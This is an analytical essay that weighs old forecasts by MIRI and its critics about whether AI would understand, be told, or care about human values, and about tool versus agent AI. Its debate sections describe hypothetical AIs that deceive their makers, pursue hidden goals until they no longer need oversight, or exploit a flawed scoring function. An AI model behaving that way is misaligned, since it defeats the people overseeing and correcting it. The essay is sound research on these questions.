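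Rob Bensinger, who later joined MIRI, answered Loosemore in a 2013 post called "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". He argued that Loosemore had overlooked the possibility that the machine understands what people meant but has no reason to act on it. According to Bensinger, programmers choose the machine's goal while it is still simple and they don't fully understand human values themselves. Their mistakes then keep directing the machine "long after it's become smart enough to fully understand our values".

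Bensinger argued that if programmers wanted to tell the early machine to adopt good values once it was clever enough to recognise them, they would have to write that instruction in code too, and there is "no ghost in the machine" that already knows what they mean by it.

Bensinger explicitly rejected the comprehension claim in 2013 while defending the argument, so the rejection isn't an excuse invented after GPT-4. He wasn't speaking for MIRI at the time, but Soares made the same point in MIRI's name two years later. However, a competent reader had already understood the argument as a comprehension claim in 2012, so people who read it that way today aren't doing so simply because of GPT-4.

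In his answer, Bensinger assumed that the goal is a piece of code that stays fixed while the machine's knowledge grows. Loosemore doubted that a capable machine would work like this. In a 2014 paper he argued that the scenario requires a machine that treats its own reasoning about its goal as infallible, even when everything else it knows suggests it has made a mistake. The exchange doesn't settle whether real AIs would work the way Bensinger assumed, and neither man could test this, because nobody had built a machine of the kind they were discussing.

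They were both arguing about a superintelligence, and they also left open what a weaker machine could do. A machine might understand human values well while it is still too weak to be dangerous, and people could then use it to help write the goal for a stronger one. Bensinger thought that only an AI that people had already made safe would be safe to ask for help. He may be right about a machine that can deceive its makers, but this is less obvious for one that can't.

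Finally, a machine that "doesn't care" may be faithfully pursuing a badly written goal, or it may have failed to take on a well-written one. Bensinger mostly described the badly written goal, as Soares did with the broom, so his essay supports the specification claim as well as the motivation claim. The comparison with contraception fits the other failure better, because evolution consistently rewarded reproduction but produced people who care about other things.

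### The sentence about understanding English

A commenter wrote that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English" under *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a LessWrong post complaining that some of Yudkowsky's public statements made people less likely to take dangers to humanity seriously. The commenter added that "EY", meaning Yudkowsky, "makes a similar point". Yudkowsky quoted the sentence and replied, "Well said. I shall have to try to remember that tagline." Critics often cite the remark, but they usually misattribute it to Yudkowsky and sometimes misdate it to 2008.

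The commenter was answering a sceptic who could imagine a machine that would someday "understand a sentence in English" but not a superintelligence controlling the planet, because the scales seemed completely different. The commenter replied that controlling Earth was only modestly harder than understanding English, in the sense that Einstein was only modestly smarter than George W. Bush. Yudkowsky had often argued that the range of human ability is tiny compared with the distance between a mouse and a person. On that scale, a machine that understands English has already covered most of the distance to one that could control the planet.

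The commenter also compared the sceptic to someone in 1950 who could believe that a computer would one day play legal chess, but not that it would beat several grandmasters. That advance took "a few decades", and the commenter doubted that going from English to controlling Earth would "take that long".

On this reading, the forecast about timing is that superintelligence will arrive within a few decades of the first machine that understands English. "Doubt" means about 30 per cent on Kent's chart, so the commenter gave this a probability of roughly 70 per cent. Yudkowsky committed to less, because he quoted only the sentence about difficulty and not the one about decades. He accepted that the remaining step was small but didn't say how long it would take. The sentence about decades gives no date for the first machine that understands English, so it gives none for superintelligence either.

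Another commenter made a good objection at the time, writing that people a few decades earlier would have agreed just as eagerly that controlling Earth was only modestly harder than playing a good game of chess, which turned out to be "almost certainly false". Defenders of the sentence replied that understanding requires a much deeper model of the world than playing a game. One admitted that they might have thought the same about chess when people believed it required intelligence.

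The forecast therefore depends on what "understanding" means. If it means everything a person brings to a sentence, a machine that understands English already has something like general human intelligence. That makes the forecast fairly safe, and sceptics can argue for a long time that its condition hasn't been met. If it means giving sensible answers to questions in English, the forecast is much bolder and its condition is easier to meet. The defenders' replies support the demanding sense, so it should get a weight of about 0.7.

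The forecast can't be tested yet in either sense. If the few decades began when chatbots started to answer questions well, most of that time is still to come.

Others in the discussion were much more cautious. One commenter thought that computers' slow progress at finding the edges of objects in pictures justified expecting AI to take centuries. Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't be too surprised if building a safe AI turned out to be easier for unaided humans than proving P ≠ NP, an unsolved problem about what computers can calculate efficiently. He had asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expected the proof to come first. An informed opponent in 2010 would probably have thought a short gap between understanding English and superintelligence unlikely, so the timing forecast would earn substantial credit if it came true.

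**The forecast about alignment.** On this reading, the sentence implies that AIs won't understand human wishes until it is too late for their understanding to help. The inference has several steps:

1. A machine will understand English only shortly before it can control Earth.
2. People will therefore have no time to use a machine that understands them but isn't yet dangerous.
3. They will have to specify human values without its help.
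4. The machines' poor understanding is therefore a major part of the alignment problem.

Only the first step comes from the sentence. The second holds only if the gap is short compared with the time research takes. If the gap were twenty years, people would have plenty of time to use such a machine. The sudden takeoff that Yudkowsky defended against Hanson makes the second step more plausible for him than for the commenter, but he also allowed for years of progress before it.

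The fourth and last step goes furthest beyond the text. Someone who thought alignment was easy could consistently accept the sentence about English, so the sentence implies nothing about alignment. It is indirect evidence of why Yudkowsky and his colleagues spent so much effort on specifying goals without help from machines. A weight of 0.2 is fair for the claim that he was committed to the first three steps, and the fourth should get almost none.

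### Weighing the three claims

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | The Outcome Pump has no common sense (2007). Yudkowsky approved the remark about English (2010). Loosemore read the argument this way (2012). | Bensinger's genie "knows" (2013). The AI that seeks smiles predicts its programmers' objections (2016). Soares and Fallenstein thought it "not sufficient" for a system to work out the intended goals (2017). |
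| Specification | Yudkowsky thought that no safe wish was smaller than a whole morality (2007). Soares called human preferences "complex, multi-faceted, and often contradictory" in his paper on value learning. | Yudkowsky recommended learning human values (2011). Soares and Fallenstein thought that agents could "inductively learn values from training data" (2017). |
| Motivation | Bensinger's genie "doesn't care" (2013). Soares's comparison with contraception makes the same point (2015). | Little. Soares stressed that an AI only follows its code (2017), so the fault often lies in the goal that people wrote. |

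Each weight below is the probability that the writings as a whole commit Yudkowsky and MIRI to the claim. The remaining probability is that they don't address it. The weights don't have to add up to 1, because someone can hold two of these claims at once.

The comprehension claim gets 0.05 if it is about a superintelligence. Three texts from different years explicitly describe an AI that understands what people want and does something else. The evidence for the claim is a story about a device with no mind, approval of another person's remark, and an opponent's interpretation. A scorer who had only the 2007 essay might give the claim 0.15, because Yudkowsky didn't rule it out there and Bensinger's answer came six years later.

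The motivation claim gets 0.95. These writers stated it directly and repeatedly from 2013 onwards. It also follows from what Bostrom in 2012 named the orthogonality thesis, the view that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The 2007 essay hardly discusses the motivation claim, so someone scoring only that essay should give the claim a lower score.

The specification claim is the hardest to weigh. If it means that nobody could write out human values by hand, it deserves 0.95. Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein all argued this, and Bostrom, whose book Soares cited, made a similar point in 2014, writing that computer languages have no built-in term for "happiness".

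It is less clear that they thought it would also be hard to train a machine to learn a good enough statement of human values from examples. They proposed this method themselves, and Soares and Fallenstein's comparison with recognising cats makes it sound promising, but they also expected it to raise serious problems. Another Arbital page, on the problem of "fully updated deference", describes the ideal as a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value to us. The page adds that such a function "probably solves the whole problem", but as of 2017 every formal proposal for learning it had failed.

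That ideal is much more demanding than judging a situation described in words, and no writer of the period said clearly whether the lesser ability would count as progress. A weight of 0.6 for this wider version seems fair. Averaging it with the 0.95 for writing values by hand gives the specification claim about 0.8.

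## Whether GPT-4 contradicted those writings on human values

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that GPT-4 should lead Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger to think alignment is easier than they once thought. All three replied under his post. The exchange is mostly about the specification claim. Both sides relied on old texts, authors' memories and what readers had understood at the time.

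### Barnett's argument

Barnett's reasoning has six steps:

1. MIRI never held that AI would fail to understand human values. It held that getting an AI to care about them would be a further difficulty.
2. MIRI did hold that specifying human values would be hard. Barnett means the task of giving a machine an explicit function whose judgements of outcomes match those of ordinary people.
3. An AI that understands human values doesn't automatically supply such a function, because it might lie or say nothing. People have to be able to consult it.
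4. The function needs to be only about as accurate as human judgement.
5. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to moral questions and usually does what people mean instead of what they literally say. Its successors will soon tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as a person can.
6. Specifying human values is therefore easier than MIRI suggested, and MIRI should be more optimistic about alignment.

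He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that alignment as a whole is easy.

The third step separates Barnett from critics who say MIRI expected machines to lack common sense. An accountant may know exactly where a company's money went, but the owners can't use her knowledge if she won't share it. GPT-4 answers questions, and programmers could use its answers to score another system's behaviour during training.

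For the second step, Barnett cited the talks and papers of 2015 to 2017 and a list of five theses by Yudkowsky. One thesis was that human values are complex, and Yudkowsky inferred from the five that making an AI friendly involves a "large bounded extra difficulty". Barnett also used Bensinger's 2013 essay against him, because the genie in it faithfully follows a badly written goal.

The fourth step is the least secure. Barnett supported it with the 2007 essay, in which the wish has to capture the judgements "you would make", and with Yudkowsky's later statement that he wasn't asking for "ideal or perfect goals", only for an AI that isn't almost certain to kill everyone. But even a modest aim can require an accurate function, because a powerful machine would find the function's few mistakes, as the machine in the 2016 story about smiles did.

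Barnett based the fifth step on conversations with GPT-4 and offered to bet on the forecast. One reader expected progress to resemble that of self-driving cars, which drove correctly most of the time long before they were reliable. But Barnett's description was fair in 2023 for everyday questions put in words, and it fits later models better.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares replied

Yudkowsky wrote that he had never since 1996 thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict "what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down". He added that anyone who thought they had shown otherwise by close reading had "arrived at a contradiction" and should start over.

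He said that people had missed a step in the argument about complex wishes. Because wishes are complex, a great deal of detail has to go into the AI's *preferences*, and nobody knows a dependable way of putting anything there. Needing so much detail makes an already shaky procedure harder and more dangerous than it would be if the target were a single yes-or-no choice. The argument is not that an AI will struggle to predict what people wish for. He compared an AI's knowledge of human values to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need good bearings, but better bearings are no reason to expect someone to build it.

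Yudkowsky also explained why readers might have misread the argument. He and his colleagues hadn't expected GPT-4, so they hadn't tried to word everything in a way that nobody could misread after it arrived. This is only partly convincing, because in 2012 Loosemore had already read the argument as a claim about comprehension, and people around MIRI therefore knew about that misreading ten years before GPT-4.

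Barnett answered that he had never said MIRI thought a superintelligence would fail to understand humans, and had explicitly denied it. He was right, since that denial is the first step of his argument. He guessed that Yudkowsky was replying to a "stock character" who stood for many worse critics. But Yudkowsky's reply bears on the sixth step. If the difficulty lies in getting values into an AI's preferences, a function that people can consult from outside the AI removes little of it.

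Soares went back to the abstract of his 2015 paper, which says that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". He took this as support for his sense that "this isn't hindsight bias". He said he had seen choosing what an AI should pursue as less than a fifth of the problem, and getting an AI to pursue any chosen thing at all as most of it. He then tried to reconstruct Barnett's case with an example in which Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. Perhaps, he suggested, Barnett thought the younger Soares would have expected an AI to need a lot of extra work before it could say what to do. Soares replied that the hard part of specification had always been picking out concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", not knowing to call an ambulance.

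Barnett asked whether ordinary people can do that. Soares answered "Nope!", at least not directly or in a form suitable for a superintelligence. He thought careful people could do it *indirectly*, by describing a process for working out what is good instead of describing the good itself.

That answer sets a standard above ordinary human judgement. Barnett objected that MIRI's examples had required only common sense, such as knowing when to stop filling a cauldron. He added that Yudkowsky would rather enhance human intelligence than build a superintelligent AI from scratch, even though enhanced humans would start with ordinary moral judgement. One defender answered that MIRI had chosen simple examples because they were easy to follow, and that enhancing people was only the least bad option. He thought a good neighbour wouldn't necessarily make a good judge or general, let alone a good ruler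 of the world.

Soares did offer a prediction. He didn't expect the coming generation of models, if trained only on text from before 1990, to invent such an indirect method when asked what superintelligent machines should do. The prediction states its condition clearly and could be scored, but it can't be tested yet because the models with early cutoffs described above are too weak for a fair trial.

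### Evidence that is merely consistent

Another critic in the thread went further than Barnett. He wrote that Yudkowsky had "very clearly" thought a major part of the problem was that AIs wouldn't understand human concepts until about the time they became superintelligent. As a test, Bensinger proposed imagining that someone went back to 2008 and convinced Yudkowsky that computers would handle language well many years before superintelligence. He was fairly sure Yudkowsky wouldn't have said that this solved a major part of the problem.

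Barnett cited the 2010 remark, praised by Yudkowsky, that controlling Earth is only modestly harder than understanding English. He said that it gave the critic's claim "some support" and that the two were at least consistent. Bensinger replied that "consistent" is very different from "supports", since every off-topic remark Yudkowsky ever made is also consistent with the claim. He accused Barnett of relying on weak evidence while dismissing what Yudkowsky and Soares had written at the time.

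A remark supports a reading only if the author was more likely to make it when the reading is true than when it is false. The sentence about English rests on Yudkowsky's often-defended view that even very unequal human minds are close together on the full scale of intelligence, so he would probably have liked it whatever he thought about alignment. If the chance that he would like it was 0.5 on the critic's reading and 0.4 otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 1.25, which would raise a weight of 0.05 on that reading to about 0.06. Barnett was right that this is some support, though it is almost none, as Bensinger argued. The remark is much better evidence about *when* Yudkowsky expected machines to understand language.

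### Why beliefs might be easier to correct than goals

Several readers asked why putting values into an AI's preferences should be so much harder than teaching it what those values are. Bensinger answered that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. An AI that reasons badly about human psychology will probably reason badly about economics and astrophysics too, so training it to do well at almost anything tends to correct this. Such training doesn't tend to correct indifference to human welfare, because an AI that doesn't care about people may still predict eclipses perfectly.

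One critic replied that this depends on what the trainers reward. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, a wrong preference costs the system as much as a false belief does. Bensinger gave three reasons for doubting this, using an AI whose makers want it to fill the universe with diamond:

- An AI that really wants to calculate digits of pi, and believes that making diamond will help it do so, behaves just like one that wants diamond. Training can't tell them apart.
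- Skills come in clusters, so getting better at some video games helps with others, but none of them makes an AI care more about diamond.
- An AI with half of the intended values feels no pull towards the other half.

The critic disputed the last point, arguing that a system that has learned never to lie, but not that lying to a murderer is acceptable, will make mistakes its trainers can punish, so feedback becomes more precise as the system improves. That seems right for mistakes that people can see. It doesn't apply to the example of pi, in which the AI makes no mistake to punish until it no longer needs its makers.

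This dispute bears on whether the motivation claim is true, but has little to do with whether MIRI made it before 2018, which nobody in the thread seriously doubted.

### "Human values" in two senses

One commenter thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most readers meant what people say when asked about their values or what they would do in a given situation. MIRI meant something closer to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. GPT-4 can describe human values in the first sense, as can almost anyone. Describing them in the second sense would take new moral ideas, and the commenter thought developing those would be as hard as autonomous scientific invention.

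He supported this with a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky described the real problem of friendly AI as communicating a category such as "good". Yudkowsky wrote that no training data could fully mark out such a category, because people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases and would have to argue about them. He said the solution had to "step outside the paradigm of induction on human-labeled training data".

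The passage supports both sides. Yudkowsky had plainly said that learning from labelled examples wouldn't be enough, so Barnett was right that MIRI didn't think motivation was the only hard part. But Yudkowsky thought the examples would fail because the standard was higher than existing human judgement, and GPT-4's answers to everyday moral questions don't test whether a model meets that standard.

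Barnett replied by citing an Arbital page about "task AGIs", systems built for a limited job. Yudkowsky recommended building these before any AI that acts on the whole of human value. According to the page, describing a task such as curing cancer without harming patients, "while still difficult, might be simpler" than describing everything people care about. Barnett concluded that MIRI had thought even the smaller specification problem hard, and that GPT-4 was substantial progress on it.

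This is the best evidence in the thread for his fourth step, because it lowers the standard in MIRI's own terms. But the page describes the smaller problem only as "difficult". Someone could have accepted that in 2015 and still expected researchers to solve the problem within ten years.

### How many bits it takes to point at human values

Another reader summarized the dispute as one about how long a message must be to specify human values. In this summary, Yudkowsky's side holds that human values are complex, so an AI is very unlikely to end up with them by chance. Barnett's side replies that the message can now be very short, a line of code that makes the AI query GPT about what is good. Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate.

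An opponent pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the system and follow its reasoning as it happens.

The short message doesn't show that human values are simple. A library's call number may have ten characters when the book has a million, and it works only because the book is already on the shelf. One commenter noted that Yudkowsky had traced human values to evolution, so they can't take more information than the human genome holds, and estimated that GPT-4 is about a thousand times larger than the genome. A theory like Yudkowsky's therefore gives no reason to be surprised that GPT-4 has room for human values, though it would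 be surprising if a tiny model represented them. The evidence leaves the 2007 complexity thesis intact and weakens only the further inference that, because values are complex, nobody could find a convenient way of referring to them.

A more technical objection is that shortening the message doesn't help if the messages for bad goals get shorter too. Suppose training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit halves a goal's chance of emerging. If human values take 1,000 bits to describe in a crude model and a goal of pleasing the supervisors for now takes 990, the second is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. In a model that knows far more, the two might take 30 and 20 bits, and the ratio would be the same. These numbers are invented, and the real gap could go either way. But they illustrate why Barnett's evidence bears on how easily people can point a machine at human values, and much less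 on whether training would produce a machine that pursues them.

Barnett had a use in mind for the pointer. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether he was literally proposing to query a future GPT about whether outcomes are good, and to train an agent on its answers. Barnett said yes, with many caveats, and thought the general strategy had a better than even chance of working to his own satisfaction. Kokotajlo objected that such an agent might find a harmful text that happens to get a high score, and produce it for that reason. Avoiding this requires solving the motivation problem, and Barnett had assumed a solution.

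### The concession about language

Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky "didn't predict" that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for instance before it could match humans in general science. He said this updated some of their models of AI.

The concession bears on the forecast that the previous section drew from the sentence about English. On that forecast, machines would understand language only shortly before they could control Earth, too late for people to use them in specifying human values. Barnett suspected that this expectation was part of why MIRI had thought specification so hard. The concession doesn't affect the claim about a superintelligence's comprehension or the claim about motivation.

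The previous section gave a weight of 0.2 to Yudkowsky's commitment to that forecast. The concession should raise that weight considerably, because it goes against the speaker's interest. Suppose someone who had held the view would admit it with probability 0.4, and someone who hadn't would say something similar with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio is then 4, which raises the weight from 0.2 to 0.5. It shouldn't go much higher, since someone who had no opinion might also say "we didn't predict it".

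### How much the testimony is worth

Texts from the time deserve the most weight, so the abstract that Soares quoted is better evidence than his memory of writing it. The 2008 passage and the Arbital page are also texts from the time, though people brought them into the debate only after GPT-4. They show that the probability of 0.6 given above to the wider specification claim covered two claims, that it is hard to train a machine to judge as well as an ordinary person and that it is hard to train one to the standard a superintelligence needs. Anyone who believed the first would also have believed the second, so the 0.6 belongs to the second, and 0.25 is reasonable for the first. The 2008 passage roughly doubles the odds of the superintelligence claim, raising its probability to 0.75. The Arbital page roughly doubles the odds of the ordinary-person claim, raising its probability to 0.4.

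Yudkowsky and Soares deny having held the comprehension view, and Soares also plays down specification. An author who never held a view will almost always deny it, say with probability 0.95. An author who did hold it may also deny it, because of hindsight or pride, say with probability 0.6. A denial therefore multiplies the odds that the author held the view by 0.6 / 0.95 = 0.63. This lowers the probability of the comprehension claim from 0.05 to about 0.03, and that of the ordinary version of the specification claim from 0.4 to 0.3.

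Bensinger vouched for the other two, having worked with them for ten years. If the three denials were independent, they would multiply the odds by 0.25 and bring the ordinary version down to 0.14. But the three worked together, discussed the argument for years and replied in the same thread, so their denials count for little more than one.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, was confident that all three would have accepted his summary of their position as readily in 2016 as in 2023. He added that none of them had ever explained it particularly clearly, and that most of their published arguments were "leaky analogies" for it. If so, they held the position but only partly expressed it in their texts, and a scorer has to judge the texts.

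Several readers said the old examples had given them a different impression. One recalled MIRI saying "over and over again" that nobody knew how to direct a general AI to do simple, everyday tasks without it wanting to take over the world. Bensinger, who had worked on the cauldron write-ups, said this was definitely not what they had meant. He said they were illustrating how hard it is to write down a formal goal that fills a cauldron and does nothing harmful, and it hadn't occurred to them to ask when a neural network might fill a real one. He now thought another example would have been better, and that they should have been more explicit about the problem of motivation.

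That admission supports the readers, but their memories are as vulnerable to hindsight as the authors' are. Other readers remember always understanding MIRI as it now describes itself. Because the thread contains memories on both sides, these memories don't change the weights. Loosemore's objection counts for more because he published it in 2012.

### Later notes and second thoughts

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the 2007 essay. He wrote that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values, which would "obviously be false". He pointed out that the example isn't about an AI, and said that the essay is about the complexity of human values. That complexity matters to a larger argument because it affects how much people would need to get a superintelligence to *want*.

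The note describes the essay's central example accurately, but it is weaker evidence of what Yudkowsky meant in 2007, because he wrote it seventeen years later and was a party to the dispute. One commenter objected that the essay also discusses powerful and intelligent genies, and that the real genie Yudkowsky had in mind was surely an AI. Another pointed out that Barnett had mentioned the essay only twice, in passing, and had already rejected the misreading that the note attacks. The note therefore answers the cruder critics but does not affect Barnett's argument.

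Barnett also looked back after a year and stood by the content of his post, but he thought his careless language had made the misunderstanding predictable. In a later comment he said his main point was that developers now have an explicit and cheap representation of human values to train with, not that those values are simple.

In LessWrong's review of 2023 posts, one reviewer argued that someone who read Yudkowsky's early essays in 2024 would know what they said better than someone who read them in 2008 and was relying on memory, even Yudkowsky himself. The reviewer is right about what the essays say, but a reader in 2024 also knows about GPT-4 and may find its absence from them more significant than anyone could have in 2008.

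Yudkowsky and Soares went on to make the motivation claim central to their 2025 book, which a later section covers.

### The verdicts

| Commitment | Weight on the record to 2017 | Weight after the debate | Verdict, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension: AI would not understand human values | 0.05 | 0.03 | Contradicted |
| Specification: nobody could write human values out by hand | 0.95 | 0.95 | Borne out |
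| Specification: it would be hard to train a machine to judge as well as an ordinary person | 0.25 | 0.3 | Contradicted |
| Specification: it would be hard to train a goal that a superintelligence could safely pursue | 0.6 | 0.75 | Not yet testable |
| Motivation: an AI that understood human values would still not be moved by them | 0.95 | 0.95 | Not yet testable |
| Machines would understand language too late to help | 0.2 | 0.5 | Contradicted, if three years is long enough to be useful |

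The claim that AI wouldn't understand human values was strictly about superintelligence, which nobody has built. But weaker machines already understand human values quite well, and nobody expects a more intelligent machine to lose that understanding, so it is still sensible to call the claim contradicted. This hardly counts against MIRI, because the texts almost certainly didn't make the claim.

MIRI's claim that no programmer could write out human values by hand has held up. The systems that now answer moral questions learned to do so from human writing and human ratings, as the claim would suggest. But this also earns MIRI little credit, because most informed sceptics in 2015 would have agreed with the claim.

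GPT-4's good behaviour is weak evidence on the claim about motivation, because that claim concerns far more capable systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that GPT-4's common sense must still count at least slightly in favour of alignment, since people would have counted a lack of it against alignment. One reader sympathetic to MIRI granted that current models do care about human preferences, but he thought the problem was always to make *powerful* AIs care robustly. He said he would change his mind if nobody could trick models into breaking their rules, even without extra filters on their inputs and outputs. MIRI's defenders would have a stronger case if more of them had named such a test.

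How much GPT-4 counts against the old writings depends mainly on the third row. Suppose someone who thought ordinary human judgement was hard to learn would have given machines a 0.2 chance of acquiring it by 2026, before any superintelligence, and an informed opponent would have said 0.4. With a weight of 0.3 on the reading that the texts held the first view, the probability implied by the texts is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.34, and the likelihood ratio is 0.34 / 0.4 = 0.85. A reader who shares Barnett's interpretation and sets the weight at 0.9 gets 0.55, and one who fully accepts the authors' denials sets it at 0 and gets 1. The row about language concerns nearly the same event, so multiplying by a second ratio for it would count the evidence twice. On these numbers, GPT-4 lowers the odds in favour of MIRI's picture by at most a factor of two, whichever reading of the texts is right.

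## Karnofsky and his critics on tool AI and agent AI, 2012 to 2019

Soares's broom and Yudkowsky's smile machine both pursue a goal by acting on the world. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky questioned whether advanced AI would act at all. He thought it would more probably work like a map application, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to its user. His critics replied that people would soon let it drive. Hardly anyone on either side gave a date, and the best-known AI systems since 2022 have first resembled Karnofsky's picture and then his critics'. How well each side did therefore depends on the year in which its forecast is scored, as with Dreyfus, whose record got worse as the years passed.

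### Google Maps and the tool

In 2012, Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend donations to the institute, which later became MIRI. One of his three main objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

Tool AIs and agent AIs both start by calculating which action would do most to raise some quantity, given the data they have. A tool then shows the user that action, its likely consequences and some alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. Google Maps is a tool that scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes it can change the settings. Watson acted as an agent when it played *Jeopardy!*, but it could work as a tool by displaying its candidate answers with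 their scores. Karnofsky thought that a tool has no motives and so no reason to deceive anyone.

Karnofsky used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. He believed that it could run as a tool, and that this "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". His main reason was that practically all existing software could run as a tool and usually did. He also suspected, though not with high confidence, that any intelligent program has to consider and score actions before choosing one, so programmers could leave out the step that carries it out.

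"Default" is a fairly weak word, roughly "probable" on Kent's chart. Karnofsky had been blunter a year earlier, in emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn said that Karnofsky's case required it to be overwhelmingly likely that the first AGI would resemble Google Maps, and Karnofsky answered, "I do think this." He added that people wait until they are very confident it is safe before connecting software to something that acts. He wrote that connecting a car to Google Maps is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

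Tallinn then restated Karnofsky's position as a probability of over 99 per cent that the first AGI would be a tool, would have no side effects, and would not be used to build another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his view but might be close enough for their purposes. Tallinn gave the same three claims together a probability of less than 10 per cent, and probably less than 1. If all three came true, the likelihood ratio would be at least 10 to 1 in Karnofsky's favour, and if any failed, at least 90 to 1 in Tallinn's. Such numbers are rare in these old arguments, but nobody can use them yet, because the forecasts are conditional on AGI and nobody has built a machine that fits the definition.

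There are two plausible readings of what Karnofsky expected to happen afterwards: AGI stays a tool, or it starts as one and people give it more freedom as they learn to trust it. The 2012 post supports the second reading, since it suggested dropping steps of human review in data collection once experience had shown that the process worked. In a comment under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky described a similar procedure for plans. People would examine the AI's plan, adjust the program until the plan looked safe, carry it out themselves and repeat this until they trusted the results, after which "more automation may be called for". Both passages are advice as much as prediction, so each reading gets a weight of 0.5.

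He also granted that somebody might build an agent to gain power quickly, but answered that such a person would ignore the institute's safety theories too. A few recklessly built agents would therefore not contradict him.

### Four rival forecasts

Tallinn replied to the map analogy that anyone with a powerful question-answering system could turn it into an agent by adding a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried the system for the best action and carried it out. He also expected competing groups to be under enormous pressure to cut the time their AI spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist but didn't think it very relevant, because the first reckless group to switch on its AI would probably win anyway.

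Yudkowsky replied in June 2012 with *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, arguing mostly about safety and expertise. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will supposedly cure cancer, people can't check for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted, so they have to take the advice on faith. This may be a good reason to worry about tools, but it implies nothing about whether people will build tools or agents.

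Yudkowsky took Karnofsky to be arguing that AI would "inevitably" develop as a tool because most software makes suggestions, and he replied that most software doesn't. A computer doesn't ask permission to reallocate its memory, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. Designers leave people out when human advice costs too much or adds too little, which he thought was usually the case. AI researchers kept people involved mainly where machines couldn't yet do something that people could. This implies the conditional claim that once an AI can do a task well enough, people will stop approving its steps.

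In the thread, Yudkowsky named several leading researchers, including DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who did not regard tool AI as the obvious answer. A commenter replied that Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, also well known in AI, thought tool AI was the most likely approach. Informed opinion was divided, so a baseline near 0.5 is reasonable.

Gwern Branwen made the boldest forecast, in a 2016 essay. West (2023), in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, quotes its central claim, that tools "will be less intelligent, efficient, and economically valuable" than agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Branwen argued that a tool has to wait for a person, while an agent can act on its own. He also argued that agents would become more intelligent as well as more useful, because a system that can choose actions can choose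 what to learn from. The comparison is conditional on both tools and agents existing, but the essay also implies a categorical claim that competition will lead people to turn their tools into agents.

One objection to the part about learning was that a translation program on a phone would process far less text in its lifetime than Google already owned. Most learning would therefore happen in advance, on pooled data, and acting in the world would add little.

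A commenter under West's question quotes a passage by Karnofsky on tool AI, but the passage mentions GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, so it can't count as part of the 2016 forecast.

The last forecast came from the engineer Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler proposed that AI would develop into a comprehensive collection of services, including the service of developing new services. AI would speed up AI research, but the improvement would happen across many systems under human guidance, not inside one self-modifying mind. Agents would be one class of product among others.

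This is a categorical claim about how AI will develop. Drexler added the conditional claim that once such services exist, "AGI agents offer no compelling value". He also thought that competition gave people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, whereas Branwen expected competition to favour agents. Drexler describes the model as partly a recommendation, and a scorer has to leave that part out. A program that books flights by itself is both an agent and a service, so the spread of such programs doesn't contradict him.

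### Three dates, three answers

In early 2023 the best-known AI systems were chatbots, which wrote answers and left users to decide what to do with them. That April, JP Addison, replying to West, called them "extremely non-agentic" and was surprised that a system could be so generally capable without agency. They were not quite tools in Karnofsky's sense, because they didn't list their options with scores or show how they had reached an answer. Hobbyists were already building Tallinn's master program as short loops that let a language model give itself instructions and run them. These agents mostly failed. They are still evidence against Karnofsky's claim that people wait until they are very confident, although a hobbyist could reasonably have thought such a weak agent was harmless.

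By early 2025 companies were selling agents that could use a web browser or edit a program's files. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) it estimated about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that before February 2025 its models wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code it merged.

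The same Anthropic report puts the share for May 2026 at over 80 per cent. METR's May 2026 estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its tests unreliable. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, though Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Change is slower outside the laboratories. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier.

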